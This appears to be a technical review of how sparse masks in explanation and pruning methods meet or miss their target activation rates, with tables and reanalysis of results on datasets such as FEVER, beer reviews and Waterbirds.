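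Suppose a mask has 100 positions and the chooser gives each one a probability of 0.3. The expected rate is 30%, and a random draw usually switches on between 21 and 39 positions. A cutoff at 0.5 switches on none, so the reader sees an empty map. The cutoff can also switch on too many positions. If 50 positions have a probability of 0.6 and the other 50 have a probability of 0, the expected rate is still 30%, but the cutoff rate is 50%. The expected and cutoff rates are sure to agree only when nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1.

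Most training objectives act on the expected or sampled rate, but the cutoff comes after training, when no loss term can correct the result. A similar problem affects the masks of Bastings and colleagues, which can hold intermediate values. At test time, each word takes whichever outcome is most likely: 0, 1 or an intermediate value. A word with a 40% chance of 0, a 35% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of an intermediate value adds 0.6 to the expected count, but the test-time rule drops it.

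### Selecting sentences and words

Paranjape and colleagues measured the sampled rate on five text datasets and averaged it over 100 runs. They compared their KL prior with the penalty that stops at a threshold. The table gives the share of sentences selected, with the reported spread in brackets.

| Dataset | Target | Threshold penalty | KL prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 20% | 17% (0.94) | 21% (1.24) |
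| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 25% | 11% (1.14) | 26% (1.67) |
| Movies (film reviews) | 40% | 38% (2.90) | 42% (3.02) |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 20% | 4% (0.84) | 22% (1.91) |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 20% | 10% (1.17) | 20% (1.61) |

The KL prior came within 2 percentage points of the target on every dataset. The threshold penalty came within 3 points on two datasets and reached half the target or less on the other three.

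A rate of 4% satisfies a ceiling of 20%, although the predictor should benefit from more text. Random selection may explain part of the gap. If each of 25 sentences has a 20% chance of selection, the average count is five, which is exactly the ceiling, but many draws exceed it. The excess averages 0.8 sentences across all draws, counting those at or below the ceiling as zero. A penalty computed on each draw therefore keeps pushing the rate down. The penalty weight may also matter, because the team chose the one that gave the best overlap with human annotations, and another might have come closer to the target.

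The spread is harder to interpret. The team calls it a variance, reported "in the number of sentences", and sees the KL prior's larger values as a sign that it adapts rationale length to each text. But random draws also vary more at higher rates. If each of 25 sentences is selected independently at the same rate, the standard deviation is 1.0 sentences at 4% and 2.1 at 22%. Some of the difference on BoolQ would therefore appear even if neither chooser adapted to the text.

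The unit also casts doubt on whether the published figures are variances, since a variance would be in squared sentences. The team capped film reviews at 36 sentences, based on their average length. If a chooser gave all 36 sentences the same probability, the standard deviation would be 2.9 at a rate of 38% and 3.0 at 42%, almost exactly the published figures. The figures could therefore be standard deviations, in which case the probabilities may have been nearly equal within each review, and a cutoff at 0.5 would leave many reviews with little or no rationale. They could also be true variances, far below the 8.5 and 8.8 that equal probabilities would give, which would mean that the choosers gave most sentences probabilities close to 0 or 1.

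### How a fixed budget at test time hides a miss

When Paranjape and colleagues score their models, they keep the top-ranked share of sentences set by the target instead of using random draws or a cutoff. This makes the results repeatable and lets them compare objectives at equal length. It also means every displayed rationale meets the target, even if the trained mask was far from it.

On BoolQ, a 25-sentence passage gets a five-sentence rationale under either objective. The chooser trained with the threshold penalty selects about one sentence per draw, so it would normally drop roughly four of the five sentences displayed. The predictor also learned to answer from about one sentence but now receives five. A reader who saw only the displayed rationales would conclude that training had worked as intended. The missed target is visible only because the team also published the sampled rates.

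The ranking step would also hide the opposite failure. A chooser that kept 60% of the sentences in training would still display only 20% at test time, and the predictor would have to work without text it relied on during training. A published top-share budget therefore describes only how much text is displayed. Showing that training met its target requires measuring the share of sentences kept before the ranking step.

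Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem because their test-time rule has no fixed budget. On the beer reviews, their model selected 13% of the words for look and 7% each for smell and palate. These rates match their targets to the nearest percentage point. Their reimplementation of the older on-or-off model reached the same rates, but only after they tried several penalty weights.

The match was looser for attention links between pairs of sentences, where a target of 10% produced 8.5% non-zero links. The test-time rule could explain this shortfall, since it can drop links that still add to the expected count.

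### Multipliers that overshoot and oscillate

Gates that switch off parts of a network match their targets most closely. Gallego-Posada and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier to train ResNet-50, an image classifier, to target rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. With one target for the whole network, the final rates were 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3%. With a separate target for each of 48 layers, the largest miss in the overall rate was 1.4 points, at the 30% target. For comparison, they searched for a fixed penalty weight that would give a smaller network a rate of 50%. The search took at least six complete training runs to come within 1 point, even though it started from two weights whose rates lay on either side of 50%.

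Meeting a target rate is easier for these gates than for a mask that explains a prediction, because the gates are the same for every image and their rate cannot vary between images. The published figures are also expected rates. For the final network, the team replaces each random gate with its median, which could create a gap like the one in the 0.3 example. They found that almost all the medians were close to 0 or 1, so the gap should be small here.

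A multiplier can make the rate oscillate as well as push it past the target. If the multiplier falls too far while the rate is low, the rate rises again and the cycle repeats. The rate in the finished mask then depends partly on when training stops. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw such oscillations, but theirs settled quickly.

Sohrabi and colleagues found larger misses when they set a ceiling of 30% for each gated layer of a smaller classifier:

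- With the ordinary multiplier update, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 points below the ceiling. One layer therefore kept about a quarter of its channels, and another only about 2%.
- With the multiplier reset to zero whenever a layer met its ceiling, the layers ended between 0 and 1.2 points above it.
- With their own update, which also responds to changes in the excess, the layers ended between 1.7 points below the ceiling and 0.1 points above it.

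Test accuracy rose in the same order, from 84.1% to 85.3% and 86.2%, which suggests that the overshoot removed channels the network could have used. The third rule still needs tuning, because increasing the weight on changes in the excess reduced the overshoot but eventually kept the rate above the ceiling. The team found it easier to tune than the ordinary update, though, because one setting worked for every layer.

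The *ConSA* method of Chen and colleagues decides how far back each attention head of a language model can look. It adds a cutoff to the multiplier. The team states that training reliably meets the target. Once the gates have settled near 0 or 1, the method switches on those with scores above zero and switches off the rest.

Because the cutoff is strict, any gate that has not settled creates a gap between the expected rate and the realised rate. With the gate settings that Gallego-Posada and colleagues use, a gate with a score of −0.5 has a 75% chance of being non-zero during training, so it counts as 0.75 towards the expected rate, but the cutoff then switches it off. A few unsettled gates would make little difference among the model's 224 key-value heads, but many could take the realised rate well below the target. The long training that follows lets the model adapt to the fixed gates but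 cannot change the rate.

Small groups of gates also limit which targets are possible. A layer of eight heads can only have activation rates in multiples of 12.5%, so a target of 30% per layer would have to become 25% or 37.5%.

### Masks that stay fully on despite a target

When Alshami and colleagues trained on birds with land or water backgrounds, some masks' activation rates did not follow the target at all. They report a "sparsity score", where lower is better. The score appears to be the activation rate as a percentage, the same quantity they use in their rate penalty. It is less clear how the score combines masks from different stages of the network.

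| Design | Target | Sparsity score |
|---|---|---|
| Masks on a second pathway, from deep layers back to early ones | 25% | 17.7 |
| Masks on a second pathway, from deep layers back to early ones | None | 71.5 |
| Masks between successive layers | 25% | 100 |
| Masks between successive layers | None | 100 |

In the team's own design, the target cut the score from 71.5 to 17.7. But that is 7 points below the target, whereas a squared penalty should leave the rate slightly above it. A cutoff at test time could explain the gap. If 15% of positions were almost certainly on and each of the rest had a 12% chance of being on, the expected rate would be about 25%, but the rate after the cutoff would be 15%. The way the score combines the stages could also contribute.

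The masks between successive layers stayed fully active (100, with a standard deviation of 0), whether or not they had a target. Even if switching positions off greatly reduced accuracy, that alone could not explain this result. With the team's penalty weight of 6, a fully active mask with a 25% target incurs a penalty of 3.4, while a classifier that guesses between two classes has a loss of 0.69. Keeping a random quarter of the positions and guessing would therefore have given a lower total loss than keeping everything. Training must have become stuck rather than settling on a sensible compromise between accuracy and sparsity.

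The direction of processing could have this effect, as the team suspects. A position that an early mask removes is lost to all later layers, because the team left out the shortcuts that earlier work used to carry information past a mask. Vanishing gradients may also contribute. At a score of 10, the slope of the sigmoid is about 1 in 22,000, so even a large penalty hardly moves the score. The schedule starts with a target of 100%, which could push scores into that range before the target begins to fall.

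A test on 200 bird species supports the idea that a mask's depth in the network matters. With masks on three blocks and a 25% target, the masks removed almost nothing, and accuracy averaged 72.8% with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. With masks on only the last two blocks, the earlier mask stayed almost fully active, while the last one was active mainly on the bird. With a mask on the last block alone, accuracy was 86.2% and varied little between runs.

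### Targets that empty background can satisfy

The target distribution used by Formby and colleagues has a mean of 28.6%. One result in their paper suggests that the trained masks had a mean value of about 0.5, well above the target, but it is ambiguous. In an insertion test on 500 photographs, the classifier's confidence stopped rising after about half the pixels had been added. They write that this point "corresponds directly to the average mask pixel intensity", but the graph's caption describes the relevant line as the average mask intensity "of the inserted pixels", which may not be the average over the whole mask.

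If the caption describes the line correctly, the line follows the mask values as the test moves from the most important pixels to the least. A plateau at 50% would then mean that about half the pixels have mask values high enough to matter. The target distribution puts 49% of pixels above 0.1, so a mask that met its target would fit this result too, and the 50% figure is weak evidence that the mask missed its target.

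The ultrasound scans, where black background largely satisfied the penalty, show a different problem, which is that a mask can meet its target and still explain little. The mask can switch off the black area without hurting classification. If, hypothetically, 65% of the frame were black, a mask with a mean of 28.6% could keep 82% of the scan itself. The map would then show little more than where the scan is, even though the rate looks selective.

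Formby and colleagues found that these masks often kept the central part of the scan. Accuracy was 95.2% on masked scans and 95.8% for an ordinary classifier, which is consistent with the masks removing little that mattered. The team suggests a second cause, that the classification loss on an easy task may give the chooser too weak a signal to find the useful regions. Their masks were more focused on harder tasks.

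A lower target would restrict the mask to part of the scan, but the right value would depend on how much of each frame is black. A designer could instead compute the rate over the scan area alone, so that a 30% target would mean 30% of the tissue in every image.

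## Image experiments that vary the target rate

Alshami and colleagues trained image networks with binary masks at seven target activation rates from 10% to 40%. Lower targets generally produced heatmaps more concentrated on the object. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same settings produced very different scores in different parts of the team's work. A mask can also score higher simply because it is smaller. Other researchers have varied the mask area for already trained classifiers, or trained masks with and without a sparsity term.

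### Birds on water and land

The seven-target experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset for testing whether a classifier relies on the background. *ExMap* (2024) describes the images as birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses and mallards, form one class, and all other species form the other. The backgrounds are either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests).

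In the Waterbirds-95% dataset, 95% of the training pictures show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so a classifier can do well in training by recognising the water. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so this shortcut fails half the time. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. An unmasked ConvNeXt-tiny, the image network that Alshami and colleagues adapted for most of their tests, classified about 94% of all test pictures correctly but only 80% in the worst group.

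The team tested two variants of its design with masks on a second, backward pathway. One has three masks, on 7 by 7, 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 grids, and the other has only the two coarser ones. The network enlarges each masked feature map to the size of the next one and adds the two.

A position in the final feature map is zero only if every mask sets it to zero. Three masks that each keep 25% of the image can together keep anywhere from 25%, if they coincide, to 75%, if they don't overlap. The displayed area of the merged mask can therefore be larger than the target rate for each mask.

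### Results from 10% to 40%

The EPG score measures how much of a GradCAM heatmap's attribution falls on the bird. The table shows the team's results on Waterbirds-95%, in percent.

| Target | EPG, three masks | EPG, two masks | Worst-group accuracy, three masks | Worst-group accuracy, two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.3 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| 15% | 81.7 | 62.3 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| 20% | 73.0 | 57.4 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
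| 25% | 74.2 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| 30% | 59.0 | 49.0 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| 35% | 56.1 | 45.8 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| 40% | 41.7 | 53.8 | 90.7 | 91.9 |
| Unmasked network | 63.5 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 |

With three masks, the EPG score fell by half as the target rate rose, apart from a small increase between 20% and 25%. The heatmaps were more concentrated on the bird than the unmasked network's at targets up to 25%, and less concentrated at 30% and above. With two masks, the score changed unevenly and was higher than the unmasked network's only at 10% and 25%. A straight line fitted to the two-mask scores falls by about 9 points for every 10-point rise in the target, but the scores typically lie about 9 points from the line. The three-mask line falls by 14 points for the same rise, and the scores typically lie 4 points from it.

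Worst-group accuracy changed much less, falling by 1.5 points with three masks and 2.1 points with two. It stayed at least 11 points above that of the unmasked network. With three masks, overall accuracy was lower at the 10% target (95.6%) than at the 40% target (96.2%), although Alshami and colleagues write that a smaller active area also improves overall accuracy.

Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy does not depend on having a target, so it must come from the second pathway or the masks it learns without a target. In a separate comparison, networks trained without a target averaged 89.3% with three masks and 88.7% with two. A 25% target raised these averages to 91.3% and 90.1%, and the standard deviations between runs were 1.1 to 2.5 points.

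A network with a low EPG score can also have good accuracy. At the 40% target, the three-mask network scored 22 points lower on EPG than the unmasked network, but its worst-group accuracy was 11 points higher. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* that deep features can already contain background information, which is one reason for caution about what such heatmaps show.

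### Different scores for the same settings

In their main results, Alshami and colleagues also report means and standard deviations of EPG scores for two of the seven targets. These scores differ from those in the seven-target experiment.

| Setting on Waterbirds-95% | Main results, mean (standard deviation) | Seven-target experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked network | 68.3 (3.2) | 63.5 |
| Three masks, 25% | 77.1 (5.2) | 74.2 |
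| Three masks, 35% | 63.0 (1.2) | 56.1 |
| Two masks, 25% | 75.0 (6.0) | 72.1 |
| Two masks, 35% | 71.7 (6.4) | 45.8 |

The seven-target experiment has one EPG score per setting and no spread, so each score probably comes from a single run. For two masks at 35%, the score is 26 points below the mean in the main results. That gap is about four times the standard deviation, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. All five scores are also lower than the corresponding means, which hints at an unreported difference in procedure, such as computing the heatmaps from another layer or at a different stage of training.

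A third set of results shows how the network performs without the extra classification losses at each stage. For the networks that keep those losses, the EPG scores at the 25% and 35% targets are the same as in the seven-target experiment, but the accuracies, averaged over four runs, are different. The EPG scores therefore appear to be the same measurements, so they do not independently confirm the lower figures.

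Even the size of the spread is unclear, because the team's results give the mean of 77.1 for three masks at 25% twice, once with a standard deviation of 5.2 and once with 0.06. If the true figure is about 6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. The 43-point drop with three masks is about five times that, so the broad trend is probably real. The 15-point rise with two masks between 20% and 25% is less than twice that and could easily be noise.

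For two masks, raising the target from 25% to 35% lowered the EPG score by 3 points in the main results but by 26 in the seven-target experiment, so the size of the drop depends heavily on which results are right. The network scored 65.8 when trained without a target, higher than with five of the seven targets.

A training choice unrelated to the target rate can affect the score as much as the target does. Removing the extra classification losses raised the score at the 35% target from 56.1 to 69.6 with three masks, and from 45.8 to 64.0 with two. These results also appear to come from single runs.

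The discrepancies also appear on CUB, the collection of photographs from which Waterbirds takes its birds. Heatmaps from the three-mask network with a 25% target scored 76.8 in the main results and 58.5 in the test of the extra losses. Those from the unmasked network scored 68.3, so the masks seem to improve the heatmaps judging by the first figure and worsen them judging by the second. Accuracy on CUB hardly depended on the target. With three masks, it averaged 88.6% with a 25% target and 88.8% both with a 35% target and without one.

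Results for a second network, ResNet-50, cannot settle the question because several of its Waterbirds figures appear to have been copied by mistake. In the test of the extra losses, these figures are identical to those for ConvNeXt-tiny. They include a worst-group accuracy of 91.3%, which the team reports as 76.0% elsewhere.

In the main results, which cover two variants on six datasets, raising the target from 25% to 35% lowered the mean EPG score in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though by varying amounts. The exception was the two-mask variant on Waterbirds-100%, where the background matches the bird in every training picture. Its score rose from 58.0 to 68.5.

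Loosening the target did not change accuracy in a consistent direction. On Waterbirds-100%, worst-group accuracy was about 4 points higher at the looser target, although the standard deviations were as large as 5 points. TravelingBirds pairs each of 200 species with its own type of background in training, then shuffles the pairs for the test. On this dataset, accuracy was about 6 points lower at the looser target, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 points.

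### How much of the trend size can explain

A mask's size limits how well it can match an object, wherever the mask is placed. Suppose the object fills a share o of the picture and the highlighted area fills a share a. The region they have in common can be no larger than the smaller of the two. Dividing by the highlighted area gives the limit on precision, and dividing by the object's area gives the limit on recall:

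precision ≤ min(1, o/a)

recall ≤ min(1, a/o)

Overlap (intersection over union) is highest when the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger one, which gives

overlap ≤ min(a, o) / max(a, o)

For a bird that fills 20% of the picture, the limits are as follows.

| Highlighted area | Highest precision | Highest recall | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
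| 40% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The bird covers about 20% of the image, so the 10% mask misses at least half the bird, and at least half of the 40% mask is background. The maximum overlap score is the same for both masks, so comparing them by overlap alone would hide this difference. Precision favours the smaller mask even if both are placed as well as their sizes allow. Randomly placed masks would have an average precision of about 20% at either size.

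If the attribution is spread evenly over the highlighted area, the EPG score corresponds to precision, the share of that area that falls on the bird. When the bird covers 20% of the image and the highlighted area equals the target rate, the highest possible score is 100 for targets up to 20%. It falls to 80 at 25%, 67 at 30%, 57 at 35% and 50 at 40%. The three-mask scores at those four higher targets were 74, 59, 56 and 42, which are 1 to 8 points below the limit.

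Under these assumptions, size could account for much of the decline above 20%, where the network lost 31 of the 43 points. It could not account for the 11 points lost between 10% and 20%, because a perfectly placed mask could still score 100 in that range.

Alshami and colleagues do not report how much of the picture the birds fill, so the close match depends on an assumed size. If birds filled 30% of the picture, the limit at the 40% target would be 75, far above the score of 42, and bird size would account for much less of the decline.

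Real heatmaps can also exceed this limit. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) notes that the EPG score accounts for the relative importance of each region, because it does not first turn the map into 0s and 1s. A heatmap can therefore concentrate on the bird even if the mask also keeps plenty of background. The three-mask networks trained without a target seem to do this. Their masks were about 71% active, so an even heatmap over that area could score at most 28 for a bird covering 20% of the image, but the networks scored about 43. The realised rate can also differ from the target, and the merged mask can be larger than any single mask.

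Two of the other datasets fit the idea that size matters more for small objects. On ImageNet-100, a set of everyday photographs, the unmasked network scored 91, which suggests that the annotated objects fill much of the picture. Raising the target from 25% to 35% lowered the masked network's score by only 1 to 2 points. On Hard-ImageNet, where the objects are often small or off-centre, the unmasked network scored 37, and the same change lowered the masked network's score by about 6 points. This was a drop of about 15%, compared with the 29% expected if size alone set the scores for small objects, because the limit falls from o/0.25 to o/0.35.

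Controlling for mask area would separate the two effects. For example, a researcher could compare each mask with random patches of the same area, or shrink the 40% mask to its highest-scoring quarter and check whether the EPG score rises to that of the 10% mask. The published comparisons of targets include neither test. They do show that the improvement at a 25% target also occurs with two heatmap methods other than GradCAM. With two masks, the score rose from 46 to 77 under Guided GradCAM and from 31 to 52 under guided backpropagation.

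### The smallest region that preserves a prediction

Once a classifier is trained, a researcher can change the mask's area without changing the model. For each picture, Fong and colleagues computed masks that keep 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of it and blur the rest. The smallest sufficient area is the first of these at which the masked picture's class score reaches that of the whole picture.

The smallest masks, at 5%, showed distinctive parts such as the fret board of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant, while masks at 20% showed much more of the object. Both maps describe the same classifier, but a reader who saw only the 5% map might think that the classifier ignores the rest of the elephant. That map shows only which small region best supports the class.

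For the photograph of a porcupine, a 15% mask scored higher than the whole picture. In the reverse test, blurring the best 20% of the picture lowered the score about as much as blurring all of it. That region was therefore enough for the prediction, and the rest of the picture gave the classifier little evidence for the class.

Fong and colleagues also tested whether the score rises steadily with area until it reaches the sufficient level. It did for 98.45% of the pictures in ImageNet's validation set, and the team concludes that the network usually adds up evidence steadily. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test compares only areas below the smallest sufficient one. With the six areas above, a picture whose smallest sufficient area is 5% or 10% has no pair to compare and would pass automatically. The steps between areas are also coarse, so if 10% is too little and 20%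 is enough, the true minimum could be anywhere between them.

The useful range of areas depends on the size of the objects. For a test of how often a map's highest point falls on the object, the team ranked pixels by adding together masks of several areas and smoothing the sum. They used areas from 2.5% to 20% for one dataset and from 1.8% to 10% for COCO, whose objects are smaller. With the VGG16 classifier, the combined maps hit the object 88.0% of the time on the first dataset, compared with 86.6% for GradCAM, and 51.5% of the time on COCO, compared with 54.2% for GradCAM.

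Later work makes the mask's area easier to vary. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025), a small network computes the mask from pixel coordinates and takes the desired area as a setting. A search then finds the smallest area that still gives an accurate prediction.

In *Extremal Contours*, Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025) replace the mask of separate pixels with one smooth closed outline. The optimisation moves the outline until the region inside preserves the classifier's internal representation of the image and the region outside does not. To control the outline's area, they penalise its difference from a target, which they varied from 10% to 70%. Small outlines clearly reduced the classifier's confidence. As the target rose, the region inside supported the class better and the region outside supported it less.

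The team also plotted results for randomly placed circles, a size control that the Waterbirds experiment lacks. If an optimised outline preserves the prediction better than a circle of the same area, size cannot explain the difference. They describe the curve as a sanity check that the outlines sit in meaningful places. However, according to the caption, the outlines were measured by class probability and the circles by similarity of internal representations, so the two may not be directly comparable.

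Their benchmark results provide another check on mask size. The team reports a sparseness index and the share of attribution that falls inside the annotated object, which is the same ratio as the EPG score. For a binary mask, the sparseness index equals one minus the activation rate, so it gives a rough estimate of each mask's area. These are the results for a ResNet-50 classifier on 100 pictures from each dataset.

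| Dataset | Method | Estimated area | Share of attribution on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Outline | 14–15% | 78% |
| ImageNet | Pixel mask of Fong and colleagues | 9% | 81% |
| COCO | Outline | 16% | 60% |
| COCO | Pixel mask of Fong and colleagues | 9% | 51% |

An advantage in precision is most convincing when the higher-scoring map is at least as large as the other. On ImageNet, the outline's slightly lower score could come from its larger area. On COCO, the outline is also larger but scores higher, so better placement must explain the difference.

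### Training with and without a sparsity term

Formby and colleagues used one target throughout, a Beta distribution with a mean of 29%, so their results show what the sparsity term does but not how the maps change with the target. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of an ordinary ResNet-18 and of their classifier.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | Trained with masks, mask off | Trained with masks, mask on |
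|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.2 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Lung CT | 72.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Brain MRI | 88.2 | 87.1 | 86.0 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |

The same target lowered performance by 8.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by less than 1 point on the lung and ultrasound scans. The team notes that the drop tends to be smaller on larger datasets with higher-resolution pictures. CIFAR-100 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a mask has little redundant detail to remove. The drop on ultrasound may be small partly because masking out the black background was largely enough to meet the target.

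The team removed parts of the training objective one at a time on CIFAR-100 to isolate the effect of the sparsity term. Without that term, the masks turned almost white and the insertion score, which measures how well a mask ranks pixels by importance, fell from 61% to 27%. The score fell only to 59% when the team removed either the loss on masked pictures or the term that keeps the internal representations of masked and unmasked pictures similar. Removing the loss on masked pictures also lowered masked accuracy to 61.3%.

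The comparison shows that the sparsity term creates a useful ranking, but not that a mean of 29% gives a better ranking than 15% or 45%. The team reports no deletion scores for the networks with parts of the objective removed.

On 500 ImageNet pictures, the full method's masks and occlusion maps had nearly equal insertion scores, at 57.5% and 57.2%. The masks did better on deletion, where lower is better, with 16.0% against 18.7%. Occlusion had steeper curves at first, but the masks moved ahead after about 20% of the pixels had been inserted or deleted. The masks' slower start could be a side effect of the target distribution, which pushes many of the important pixels to similar values near 1, leaving little information about which should come first.

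The masks also made the classifier less dependent on backgrounds. The team pasted ImageNet objects onto random scenes, such as forests, beaches and cities. Their classifier was right 60.0% of the time with the mask on and 57.3% with it off, compared with 57.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On normal ImageNet pictures, the classifier with the mask on was 2.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 difficult photographs of objects in misleading settings, accuracy was 2.1% with the mask and 2.0% for the ordinary classifier, a difference of about eight pictures.

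In *The Loupe*, Sengodan (2025) varied the weight of an L1 sparsity penalty, which limits the total of a soft mask. The mask multiplies an image transformer's features on a 28 by 28 grid. Raising the penalty weight from 0.05 to 5 lowered accuracy on the CUB bird photographs from 91.7% to 90.5%, still above the 88.4% that the same network reached without a mask.

Sengodan does not report how much of the image either mask covered. The heavier penalty could have made the mask more selective, or it could have lowered its values at every position while later layers compensated. The example maps outline the top 5% of positions, which would cover the same area at any penalty weight.

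### Which heatmaps people preferred

Alshami and colleagues asked 107 people to compare heatmaps for 100 pictures from Waterbirds-100%. Each person saw 25 pictures, each with one GradCAM map from the unmasked network and one from the network with masks, in random positions. The researchers asked them to pick the map that centred more precisely on the main object and extended less onto its surroundings. Participants picked the masked network's map in 70.7% of 2,675 comparisons.

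The team's significance test treats every choice as independent, although each person made 25 choices and about 27 people judged each picture. But even if everyone who saw the same picture had made the same choice, leaving only 100 independent votes, a split of about 71 to 29 would be very unlikely if people had no preference.

People were asked where a heatmap lay, which is close to what the EPG score measures, and not whether the map explained the network's answer. A hand-drawn outline of the bird would probably have won most comparisons too, even though it contains no information about the network. If a network relied on the background, an accurate map would highlight the water, and the instructions would lead people to reject it.

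The participants saw GradCAM heatmaps instead of the learned masks. The study included only one masked network, and the team does not state its target rate. The result supports the claim that adding masks moved the heatmaps towards the birds, but gives no reason to prefer a 10% target over 25% or 40%. To compare targets, a study could show people maps from networks trained at each rate and ask them to predict how the network would classify the same bird on a different background.

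## Text experiments that vary the target rate, and tests with readers

Text has an advantage over images for studying the target rate because annotators have marked the relevant passages in several datasets. Researchers can therefore compare the share of words a mask keeps with the share that people marked. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and use small networks or early transformers. They are now mainly of historical interest, and work from 2025 and 2026 involves larger language models and more human readers.

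### Comparing methods at equal rates

Bastings and colleagues tuned their HardKuma mask and the older on-or-off mask, which they call Bernoulli, to keep the same share of words in beer reviews. They also list a baseline from Lei and colleagues that gives every word an attention score and keeps the highest-scoring words. The table shows each method's precision in percent.

| Method | Look (13% kept) | Smell (7% kept) | Palate (7% kept) |
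|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Bernoulli mask | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma mask | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

The gap is widest for palate, where 10% of the words HardKuma selected fell outside the marked passages, compared with about 20% for the Bernoulli mask and 35% for attention. All three methods selected 7% of the words, so selection length cannot explain the difference.

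At unequal rates, such a comparison would mean little, because the rate ties precision and recall together:

recall = precision × activation rate / annotated share

Annotators marked 18.5% of the words as describing a beer's look, according to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), so HardKuma's 98.1% precision corresponds to a recall of about 69%. Precision and recall rank two masks in the same order when both masks select the same share of words. Otherwise, the shorter mask can have higher precision and the longer one higher recall, and neither result shows which method picks better words.

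The experiments in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* show that comparing methods at different target rates can be misleading. The team trained several methods at targets of about 10%, 20% and 30% and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. On beer appearance, a method called FR beat one called Inter_RAT at every target, by 9 to 32 points. But FR scored 50.8 at 10%, while Inter_RAT scored 59.0 at 30%, so a reader who saw only those two results would choose the weaker method.

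Even when methods share the same rate, their ranking can depend on what that rate is. A third method, NIR, led FR by 5 points at 10% and trailed it by 7 points at 20%. The team used one random seed throughout, so some of these differences may be noise.

The target also limits the F1 score that any mask can reach. The next table gives FR's scores, with the highest possible score at each target in brackets. The limits follow from the annotated shares.

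| Aspect | Share annotators marked | F1 at 10% | F1 at 20% | F1 at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 18.5% | 51 (70) | 80 (96) | 72 (76) |
| Aroma | 15.6% | 64 (78) | 69 (88) | 53 (68) |
| Palate | 12.4% | 60 (89) | 52 (77) | 40 (58) |

For each aspect, FR scored highest at the target closest to the share of text that annotators had marked. A good F1 score therefore depends partly on whether the designer correctly guessed how much annotators would mark. Some researchers now openly base the target on the annotations. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) aimed for about 15% because annotators had marked roughly 10% to 20% of the text in its datasets.

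*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses two methods to avoid choosing a single rate. The first averages the F1 score over 19 selection sizes. The second keeps as many words in each text as annotators marked there, which makes precision and recall equal but works only where annotations exist.

Shen and colleagues compared LimitedInk, their model for extracting rationales of a chosen length, with other methods without matching the rates. They reported LimitedInk's results at the length that gave the best task score, which was 40% of the text for the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The results they list for the KL prior on FEVER match those Paranjape and colleagues obtained with a target of 20%. LimitedInk had a higher task score (0.90 against 0.85) and recall (0.67 against 0.50), but lower precision (0.28 against 0.37). Selecting twice as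 much text could produce all three differences even if LimitedInk were no better at choosing words.

### Accuracy and agreement as the target rises

Paranjape and colleagues varied the target on FEVER, where a model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. As the target rose, the models extracted longer rationales and became more accurate, while their agreement with the short human rationales fell. At the same target, models trained with the KL prior were consistently more accurate than those trained with the penalty that stops at a threshold.

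In their tests with a learned target on FEVER's validation set, a model that kept 14% of the sentences had a task score of 85.6 and an overlap score of 45.7. A model that kept 96%, almost seven times as many, scored 2.9 points higher on the task (88.5) and 9.5 points lower on overlap (36.2).

Agreement could fall for the longer masks even if they covered the right passages. Annotators marked roughly a fifth of the text in FEVER, judging by the score of a mask that keeps everything, so a mask that keeps more than a fifth has to include unmarked text. The overlap score is also lenient. It counts a passage as a match when its intersection over union with an annotated passage exceeds 0.1, which is why keeping nearly everything still scores 36.

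The trade-off depends on the dataset. On film reviews, increasing the share of sentences kept from 45% to 98% raised the task score from 87.0 to 91.0 on the validation set, while overlap fell only slightly, from 25.6 to 24.2. On the test set, keeping the whole review scored 47.3 on overlap, higher than the 39.6 for the KL prior at its 40% target, even though a mask that keeps every sentence explains nothing.

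Bastings and colleagues classified sentences from film reviews into five levels of sentiment while varying the share of words the mask kept. Accuracy stopped improving well before the mask kept every word. With HardKuma, validation accuracy reached the full-text level at about 40% of the words. That model scored 45.8% on the test set, compared with 42.2% for a Bernoulli mask and 47.4% for the full text. Many of the words it dropped had neutral sentiment, which would explain why dropping them lowered accuracy so little. On the beer reviews, HardKuma's advantage over the Bernoulli mask was largest for short selections and shrank as both kept more text.

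Selecting more text does not always improve accuracy. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, as the target rate increased across three settings, FR's accuracy on beer appearance rose from 82.2% to 87.7% and then 90.9%, but its accuracy on aroma rose from 86.7% to 90.5% and then fell to 83.2%. With one seed per setting, it is hard to tell whether the drop is real.

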